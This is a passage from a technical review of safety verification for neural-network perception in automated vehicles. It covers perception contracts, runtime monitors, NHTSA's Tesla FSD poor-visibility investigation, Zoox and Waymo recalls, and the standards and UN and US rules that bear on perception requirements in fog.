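A proof can also leave out an unpredictable sensor's readings and rely instead on a perception contract, which specifies the acceptable perceived values for every true state of the vehicle. If a lane-keeping car is 0.20 m left of centre, for example, the contract might accept any estimate from 0.10 to 0.30 m.

Such a contract is useful under two conditions, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) calls conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the perception system's output always lies within the accepted set. Correctness means that the controller's response to every accepted value keeps the vehicle safe. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the equations of motion, without images or a neural network, but they need data to assess conformance.

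Suppose a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stopped vehicle and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop, plus 3 m for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so it must decide to brake while the true distance is at least 21.75 m. If the contract limits the error to 10% of the true distance, the perceived distance at that point can be as high as 1.1 × 21.75 = 23.925 m. A controller that brakes whenever the perceived distance is 23.925 m or less is therefore safe for every error within the contract, and its threshold is about 2.2 m higher than it would need to be with exact perception.

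A wider bound makes the car brake earlier. With a 10% bound, it may start braking when the vehicle is still 26.6 m away. If fog raised the bound to 30%, the threshold would have to be 28.3 m, and the car might start braking at 40 m. A missed vehicle has no perceived distance, so the contract must also limit misses. Allowing five missed frames in a row at ten frames per second would add another 7.5 m.

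The 10% in this example has to come from measurements, since nobody can derive it from the network. For a lane-keeping system, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) instead first calculates how large the perception error can become before the controller could steer the car out of a safe region, then compares this limit with measured errors. The comparison covers only the conditions in the data.

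Miao and colleagues tested what happens when the bound fails. They ran 54 scenarios in CARLA in which one car followed another, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but when the car used a YOLO detector and a lane-finding network, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The other 45, in rain and fog, all ended in a collision or a lane departure.

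They then trained another network to estimate which true states could have produced each perceived value, and made the controller act on the most dangerous of them. This rescued 33 of the 45 scenarios and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state had at some point fallen outside the estimated set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The results are encouraging as engineering, but they do not prove safety for these networks, because the safety theorem requires 100%.

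The conformal margins from the previous section can also serve as the error bound. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, the F1/10 car's estimates were worst near the corner. Separate bounds for nine regions, estimated from simulated runs, gave a 95% guarantee that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls for five seconds. *VISION-SLS* (2026) builds the error bound into the car's path planning and reports 100% safety in a similar setting, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee also depends on a valid error bound.

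*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested a contract of this kind on a small, real quadcopter landing on a pad that it located with a camera. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors within a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. The learned set around each estimate of the pad's position failed to contain the true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. A controller that used these sets landed the quadcopter safely, while one that used only the raw estimate did not.

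The setting was much easier than a road. The pad carried a printed marker designed for cameras, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own position. The main error came from poor timing between these two systems, not from a network's perception errors. The trial shows that a controller can use an error bound effectively on real hardware, but it gives little evidence that such a bound would hold in traffic.

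### Ranges recorded inside the network

A car cannot check a perception contract while driving because it has no access to the true distance, but it can always read the values inside its own network. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) therefore bases its input set on those values instead of on pixels.

One study examined a network from Audi that uses images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to compute the next point for the car to drive towards. For each neuron in a layer near the output, the researchers recorded the lowest and highest value over the training images. The verifier then checked only the last few layers of the network, for every combination of values within these ranges. Because the proof assumes that the values stay within these ranges, a runtime monitor would warn during driving if any neuron left its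 range.

Separate ranges for each neuron allow combinations of values that no training image produced. If two neurons both vary between 0 and 1 in the training data but always stay within 0.1 of each other, their ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. If the output is three times their difference, the ranges allow any output from −3 to 3, but in the training data it stays between −0.3 and 0.3. Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the largest and smallest differences between adjacent neurons.

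To express a condition such as "the road bends to the right", they trained a small classifier that reads the same neurons. The verifier could then prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the classifier detects a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests going straight on, which would be a more useful guarantee. The classifier also makes mistakes, and if it misses a right-hand bend, the proof does not apply to that image. For traffic in neighbouring lanes, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the network discards such details before its last layers.

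Cheng and Yan (*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, 2020) tried the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car steered by camera. They verified the part of the network after its image-filtering layers, drove the car round a track, and widened the verified input ranges whenever an image produced values outside them. Proving the property again for the wider ranges took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. This was faster because the bounds stored from the original proof are usually loose. In their small example, the original proof allowed a neuron to reach 12, but an exact calculation showed that it reached only 6.2 even with the wider inputs.

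They report computing times but not how safely the car drove or how often the monitor raised an alarm. On a large network, false alarms could be frequent. After 100,000 independent frames, the next ordinary frame has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of setting a new high or low for a given neuron. With 1,000 neurons, up to 2% of frames could trigger an alarm, or 36 a minute at 30 frames per second. Cheng and Yan added a buffer to each range, which reduces false alarms but makes the property harder to prove.

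When the monitor raises no alarm, the proof applies to the current frame, so the output is certain to have the proved property, however rare or common such frames are. But that property is usually weak, and the absence of an alarm does not show that the network has interpreted the scene correctly. If fog hides a pedestrian, the neurons may take values typical of an empty road, well inside every monitored range.

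Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, aims for a stronger property, that the output is close to the correct answer. He trains a lane-finding network so that its output stays within a tolerance of a training image's label whenever the network's internal values stay close to those for that image. The tolerance cannot be very small, because two attempts to mark the lane centre in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differ by 10 pixels. The guarantee also applies only to the training image's label, so if a new image has similar internal values but shows a different lane position, the network can be wrong without violating the guarantee.

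### How well monitors detect failures

Other monitors try to predict failures directly instead of checking a proof's assumption. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents one for a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving scenes. The monitor summarises the detector's internal values over four frames (1.5 seconds) and estimates whether the detector has just failed to detect a road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. About 15% of the test frames contained such a failure. The table gives the monitor's performance at four alarm settings and what the rates imply for every 1,000 frames.

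| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | False-alarm rate in other frames | False alarms per 1,000 frames | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 203 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 425 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 544 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 643 | 18% |

If alarms were raised on randomly chosen frames, 15% would be genuine, so the monitor adds only a little information. At the most lenient setting, it fails to flag half of the frames with a miss and still produces a false alarm about every two and a half seconds, which is too often for a car to brake each time. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

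They also trained versions to predict misses in advance. The AUROC, a standard score for such monitors, is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen frame with a miss as more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.69 for the current frame and 0.67 for a frame 2.5 seconds later, the time the car in the braking example needs to stop. This does not mean the monitor gives 2.5 seconds of warning, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses now is often still missing from its output 2.5 seconds later, and the test did not separate such cases from new failures.

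Monitors for trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users will move, score much higher. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.95 when the monitor had the statistics of the changed conditions. Without them, the AUROC fell to 0.895 and the average delay before an alarm rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps. At ten steps per second, a car at 100 km/h would travel 23 to 34 m in that time.

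Monitors that check forecasts of other vehicles' movements have an easier task than monitors that check detection, because the car can compare each forecast a moment later with what the vehicle did. The car gets no such correction when it never detects a pedestrian.

A common type of monitor keeps a running total that rises when recent errors look abnormal and falls when they look normal. It triggers an alarm only when the total reaches a threshold, which delays the warning. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens this delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem in which the designer fixes the acceptable rate of false alarms and then minimises the worst-case delay. A safety requirement for a monitor should therefore state both the false alarm rate and the worst-case delay.

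*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends watching for sudden changes and slow drift over separate time spans. On a car, a sudden change might be a splash of mud, and slow drift might be a lens that gets dirtier over weeks. Production cars also have monitors for such problems, including Tesla's system for detecting camera degradation.

### Familiar inputs and redundant sensors

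Any monitor that looks for unusual inputs can fail to flag an ordinary scene that the network gets wrong. Yatbaz and colleagues tested the detector's own confidence as an alternative, with low confidence as the alarm signal, and the AUROC was 0.44, worse than chance. They suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so more confident detections of the others.

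A second sensor can expose such errors without a check for whether the input is unusual. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar does not, one of them must be wrong, even if both inputs look normal. A camera might have shown that the hallway wall continued where the F1/10 car's lidar showed an opening, although nobody tested this. Yatbaz and colleagues object that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost, but this matters less for vehicles that already have a camera and lidar.

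The monitor cannot tell from a disagreement which sensor is right, and braking whenever either one detects something would mean braking for the phantom objects of both. It also gets no warning when both sensors miss the same object. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames and the lidar in 3%. If the misses are independent, the sensors disagree in 4.9% of frames and both miss the pedestrian in only 0.06%. If fog makes the lidar miss the pedestrian whenever the camera does, they disagree in 1% of frames and both miss in 2%. The monitor then raises about a fifth as many alarms, even though both sensors miss the pedestrian 33 times as often.

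## Crashes, federal investigations and recalls

Vehicles on public roads meet conditions that nobody selected for a test, and some of the resulting failures enter public records. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They must also file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if a software update can fix it. These records seldom contain enough detail to reconstruct what a camera or lidar recorded.

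### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), the system under investigation, steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, and a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. A crash can therefore involve failures of the neural network, the warning system and the driver.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after four crashes. The cars had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury.

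By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

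In the 2024 document, NHTSA questioned whether the system reacts appropriately to poor visibility. In the 2026 document, it instead described a failure of Tesla's degradation detection system, which is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras are impaired. The alleged defect is therefore in a runtime monitor. Even a perfect monitor would only tell the driver to take over in fog, without helping the cameras detect a car.

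To be useful, the warning must come when the car enters the fog, before an obstacle appears. For example, a car at 65 mph (29 m/s) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 70 m to stop. If visibility is 100 m, an attentive driver who brakes within one second of seeing a stationary car stops within about 99 m. A driver who relies on FSD and needs 2.5 seconds to take over travels about 73 m before braking and hits the stationary car at about 51 mph.

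Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

Another change in 2024 may have made warnings easier to miss. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks why an update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds in harmless conditions.

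None of the verified input sets described earlier covers these crashes. Saturating glare changes pixels far more than the pixel balls allow, and the low-sun pictures of Ghalan and colleagues had no glare. Their fog set is closer, but the property checked on it concerned only steering, not whether the car detects a vehicle ahead. The braking proof by Geng, Li and colleagues included a stopped vehicle but no variation in fog. No set contained dust. Miao and colleagues tested car-following in rain and fog, but they used simulated runs rather than a proof over a set of images.

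### Crashes missing from the count

The count of nine is a minimum, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes that this could have led to under-reporting. The inquiry also covers only conditions that a car cannot clear for itself, and NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. A crash on a wet night might therefore not qualify, even if the network failed.

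Human supervision also hides failures. If FSD fails to detect a stopped car in fog and the driver brakes in time, no crash report follows. Such interventions would be a better measure of perception than crashes, but drivers also intervene for many other reasons, such as a wrong turn.

Public records can omit decisive details even after a fatal crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports on a crash on Route 55 in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version is redacted. People outside the investigation don't know what the cameras recorded, so they can't tell whether visibility played a role.

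### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that people drive with their eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras and a good enough neural network. Using only cameras also avoids conflicting readings from different types of sensor. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, Musk conceded in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. Engineers had reportedly warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

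The results of Wang and colleagues partly support Tesla. Radar was not a simple fix for fog and snow, and training on real bad weather improved their camera detector, which suggests that a company with millions of cars could correct part of the problem by collecting more examples. In one of the public posts that NHTSA quotes, Tesla goes much further, stating that because its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". But more training data cannot recover contrast that fog has reduced below the camera's noise.

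On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare. If this means the network takes the sensor's raw measurements as input instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail that the processing discards. It could not restore saturated pixels, and it would do little against fog or dust. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

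NHTSA also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements are accurate. Musk had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla had written that it "can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a customer's video. A successful drive in snow shows that the system can sometimes drive in such conditions. But a design domain of "all conditions" would include images in which the road is not visible at all, and no network can steer using such images.

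The fourth request in the July letter has drawn the most attention. It covers emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted while answering earlier questions. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. 快科技's article suggests that Tesla may have known for a long time that removing radar was risky, but the title alone is weak evidence for this. Fog and dust weaken radar waves very little, so radar could plausibly have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead. To test this, investigators would need the recordings from each crash, which the public documents do not include.

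Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In the letter, NHTSA also asked for figures on how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. This one covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to 快科技.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody can respond to a warning. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day into how Tesla certified the vehicle under federal safety standards, not how it performs in poor visibility. A Cybercab has to slow down or stop by itself when it detects degraded cameras, so a delay like that of the alerts in the nine crashes would be a more serious fault.

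### A robotaxi in smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The event took place in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote employee guided it in reverse, and firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with traffic cones. No one was hurt. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles in July.

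Of these recalls, this one is most clearly connected with perception in bad visibility, though the evidence is still thin. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the form companies use to notify NHTSA of a defect, Zoox states that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), also refers to a failure to detect. But Zoox left the field for the cause blank. Its new software, released on 15 July, "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke, so the old version must have been able to detect some smoke. The car may have classified this smoke wrongly, detected it too late, or detected it and continued.

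Zoox's vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so adding sensors alone does not solve the problem. Radar can detect a fire engine behind smoke, but the software must still recognize the smoke as a reason to stay away.

None of the verified input sets described earlier contains such a scene. The fog formula assumes uniform density, whereas smoke often forms a plume with clear air on either side. Suppose a plume begins 20 m from the camera, is 10 m thick and lets through 5% of the light from a fire engine just behind it. Uniform fog that hid the engine equally well would have a visibility of 30 m, and a patch of road 10 m from the camera would keep only 37% of its contrast, whereas with the plume the same patch is clear. A verifier could let the fraction of light that gets through vary by pixel, but then the set would include pictures in which the smoke hides everything. No network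 can find an object that left no trace in the image, so the right property to verify for those pictures is that the car stops or keeps out.

Zoox says it has had no other event of this kind, but a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how often its cars had encountered heavy smoke. The problem extended beyond Zoox. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week earlier the head of NHTSA had warned companies about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. He gave them until the end of July to fix the problem. The Next Web lists smoke and flares among the things the vehicles had failed to recognise.

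Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns a person lying on the ground right beside a vehicle that is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. In rare cases, the vehicle could drive off because it had stopped detecting the person. This failure to track a road user does not require bad weather. A pixel ball around one image could not represent it, because the fault occurs across successive frames.

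### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

Bad weather can also cause a failure when perception works. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

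The network detected the flood water, so a proof that it does so would have held, but it would not have prevented the loss of Waymo's car. The unsafe step was to continue after the detection. The filing does not fully separate perception from planning, though, because the software may not have had a reliable estimate of the water's depth, which a camera cannot measure from the surface. None of the input sets described earlier contains standing water, and adding it would have helped only if the verified property had also required the car to stop.

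Waymo first changed the design domain instead of the software. On the day of the event, it used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It handles widespread snow similarly. Such limits can protect passengers immediately, but they work only if forecasts and maps show the danger before the car arrives.

Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. The table lists events from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later ones from the November recall documents, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

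| Period in 2026 | Events | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | – | Waymo installed new software on all affected vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed lanes |

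In its July filing, which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says that in the May events the software may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is an error of judgement that can occur even if the network has located every cone, and the second is at least partly perceptual. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones and changed the order of priorities. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, which limits the harm from either error.

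The problem continued after the June update, with eleven events in October and November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the update made the events less frequent without knowing the number of freeway miles driven before and after it. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide.

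Another incident shows that the meaning of a scene can depend on movement. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a Waymo car tried to pass a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which an officer holds back all lanes to slow the traffic behind. Rivers adds that the robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder. Its sensors may well have detected the patrol car, but in a single frame, a patrol car holding back traffic can look the same as one that is just driving slowly.

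Waymo filed two recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles by Rivers' account. One concerns the closed lanes and the other manual traffic control, because cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. The cars had apparently stopped at first, but they might have done so for another reason, so the stop does not prove that the software understood the signal. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for a recall the previous year, describes a similar sequence in which cars stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. They had evidently responded to the bus, so a complete failure to detect it is unlikely.

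A fault may persist after a recall. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began examining Waymo's school-bus remedy on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the company finished installing it.

The earlier proofs included no construction zones, hand signals or school buses, but unlike smoke, such scenes would be easy to put into an input set. A pixel ball around a clear photograph of a row of cones contains that photograph by definition. Choosing the property to prove is harder. "Every cone is detected" does not imply that the car stays out of the lane, and "the car never enters a closed lane" is too strict, because entering one may be the only way to avoid a collision. For a school bus or a police officer, the property has to cover a period of time, because the car must remain stopped until the signal ends. Most of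 the image proofs described earlier cover only one image at a time, so they cannot establish such a property.

### What fleet crash rates leave out

Rivers quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which would be a very good overall record despite these recalls. The article doesn't give the number of miles driven or the comparison group, so the figure is hard to interpret. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets, at the same times and in the same weather. If the human figure includes crashes on icy or flooded roads that Waymo's cars avoid, part of the difference is due to those conditions.

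The low crash rate is consistent with the recalls. It does not count incidents in which a car enters a construction zone and hits nothing, even if workers have to jump aside. It also averages over conditions. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of miles and human drivers crash equally often in all weather. A fleet with 99% fewer crashes than humans in clear conditions and four times as many in fog would still have 95% fewer overall.

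Measuring the serious-crash rate in fog separately would take an enormous amount of driving. If human drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 15 million miles in fog without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. If 1% of the fleet's miles are in fog, that means 1.5 billion miles in total, all with software similar enough for the miles to count together. A fleet that suspends service in dense fog would take even longer and would collect no data in the fog it avoids.

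NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage starting in July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether FSD, another assistance mode or the driver was in control. The agency could use these figures to calculate crashes per mile with FSD engaged, but not the rate in fog or glare, because the mileage request does not cover visibility. The result would also describe cars with a human supervisor, so it would not be comparable with the crash rate of a driverless fleet.

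## What a specification for perception must state

Someone has to decide in advance what a vehicle must detect and at what distance, because fleet crash rates do not measure how well it detects a stopped car in fog. Standards and regulations set out how manufacturers should analyse hazards, describe operating conditions and argue that a vehicle is safe, but manufacturers choose most of the numerical requirements themselves.

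### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. If a camera records fog correctly and the network then misses a car, nothing has malfunctioned in the standard's sense. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases. Manufacturers have to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a weakness in the design, and then reduce the risk. They also have to argue that the risk from conditions nobody has identified yet is acceptably low, but they set the criteria for that themselves.

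ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI components. Engineers derive a network's safety requirements from what the vehicle has to do, describe the inputs the network will receive, and check that the training and test data represent those inputs. A network meant to work in fog therefore needs training and test data that include fog, but the document does not specify a visibility level or a value for epsilon.

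ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for describing the design domain, including roads, weather, airborne particles and light. Ghalan and colleagues treated their highway and their arterial as separate domains because road type and geometry are main attributes in the standard. With this vocabulary, a manufacturer can write "fog with a visibility of at least 100 m" instead of just "fog". This is an improvement, but someone still has to translate the description into images.

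UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It lists the topics an argument has to address, including perception, but sets no pass/fail thresholds. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the closest of these documents to the proofs described earlier, because it explains how to choose and apply formal methods to test the robustness of neural networks. It is not specific to vehicles, and its users supply both the input set and the property, so a team could follow it fully and still prove robustness only to a change of one grey level.

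According to Ghalan and colleagues, the automotive standards all assume that engineers can list the ways a component might fail, but the end-to-end networks that drive best are the hardest to analyse this way.

### The rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

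Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of member countries object within six months, so the deadline is the end of January 2027. The working group already expects at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The January draft of the global regulation requires an automated system to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving, but Sidley notes that it sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft relies instead on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after launch. The evidence comes from track tests, road tests and simulation, and Sidley does not list formal proof among the methods.

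The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore choose different detection distances for the same fog and both comply. A careful driver slows down in fog, so the benchmark has implications for poor visibility, but each manufacturer has to work out the numbers.

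UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m for speeds up to 60 km/h. Manufacturers must also explain how the system copes with conditions that shorten this range. Regulators can therefore set a numerical requirement for perception, although this rule does not specify the range required at a given visibility.

In an annotated draft of the EU's separate rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Commission (2021) asked manufacturers to describe the design domain and the system's basic performance, including object and event detection. A regulator can check a vehicle against this description, but a manufacturer can reduce what it has to prove by declaring less.

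The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all, part or none of the global regulation. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt it, partly because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

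NHTSA is instead planning its own rule. Its entry in the regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, states that there is currently "no uniform approach" to assessing these vehicles. The agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and test them in ways that are objective, practicable and repeatable. It has scheduled a first request for comments for October 2026 and has not yet set any requirements.

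FMVSS 127, the US standard on automatic emergency braking for ordinary cars, sets numerical requirements. Systems must work at up to 90 mph and avoid collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in several test scenarios. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending major manufacturers' compliance deadline by two years, to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests showed that systems in 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The standard's requirements apply to the whole vehicle, so they do not specify how far its camera must see.

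### The figures NHTSA requested from Tesla

The most detailed public list of what a regulator wants to know about perception in bad visibility comes from an investigation. In requests 6 to 8 of its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks what role each camera or other sensor has played in detecting objects since 2020, and then how the system behaves when visibility falls. Tesla has to name the conditions that

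- may reduce the system's ability to detect a path forward,
- the system recognises while staying engaged,
- the system recognises before handing control to the driver, and
- the system cannot recognise.

The last item is the most valuable and the hardest to answer, since Tesla can list only the blind spots it has found.

For each condition that leads to a handover, NHTSA wants the time from when the fog or dust comes into view to its recognition, from recognition to the decision and the first alert, and from the alert to disengagement. Suppose a car at 65 mph (29 m/s) recognises a fog bank 1.5 seconds after it comes into view and alerts the driver half a second later. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the car has travelled 130 m before anyone brakes, and stopping takes another 70 m. Adding these distances shows that a car standing just inside the fog bank is safe only if the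 fog bank was recognisable from about 200 m away, which can't be worked out from any one of the intervals alone.

In Request 8, NHTSA asks Tesla how far away the system can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must give each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and state the visibility or fog density where known.

These are the right quantities, but a maximum distance is a weak measure. A system that detects a car at 150 m in one frame out of a hundred has a greater maximum than one that always detects it at 120 m. The letter also does not specify the object to be detected, and the fog-chamber measurements showed how much a number plate differs from a tyre. Stating a detection probability and a reference object would make the answers comparable.

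In request 15, NHTSA asks for the data behind such a probability, but only for the monitor that detects poor visibility. Tesla has to report how often two versions of this monitor raised correct alarms, raised false alarms and missed problems, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training and test data contained. Request 16 concerns updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

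### One fog specification, step by step

A requirement for a single hazard shows how much has to be added before anyone can test or prove it. The numbers below are illustrative. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a damp road where it can brake at 4 m/s², and its computer and brakes take half a second to respond. It needs 10 m plus 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop, so a first draft might read:

**In all fog with a visibility of at least 100 m, the system detects a stopped car no later than 60 m away.**

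At a visibility of 100 m, 17% of the light from an object 60 m away reaches the camera, according to the fog formula. To convert this to pixel values, the specification needs the brightness of the fog and the camera's exposure, response curve and noise. It should cover only daytime, when the formula generally holds.

Engineers then have to check the formula on the network itself. Ghalan and colleagues found that the formula reproduced simulated fog fairly well but changed the network's steering far more than the simulated fog did. Engineers could place a car at known distances in real fog, measure the visibility, and compare the network's confidence on the real images with its confidence on images made by the formula. If confidence was up to 0.1 higher on the formula's images, engineers would have to prove a confidence of at least 0.6 on those images to guarantee 0.5 in real fog. The guarantee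 would be only statistical, because the 0.1 comes from a sample of real fogs.

**The range of cars and backgrounds.** Suppose a pale van has a brightness of 0.75 and the fog behind it has a brightness of 0.80. They differ by 13 grey levels up close but by only 2 at 60 m. If the camera and network together need a difference of 5 grey levels, they cannot meet the first draft of the specification for this van. Excluding pale vans from the specification would make a proof possible but would not make the car safer.

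Driving more slowly helps. At 13 m/s (47 km/h) the car stops within 28 m, and at that distance the van still differs from the fog by 5.6 grey levels. The perception specification therefore has to include the vehicle's speed.

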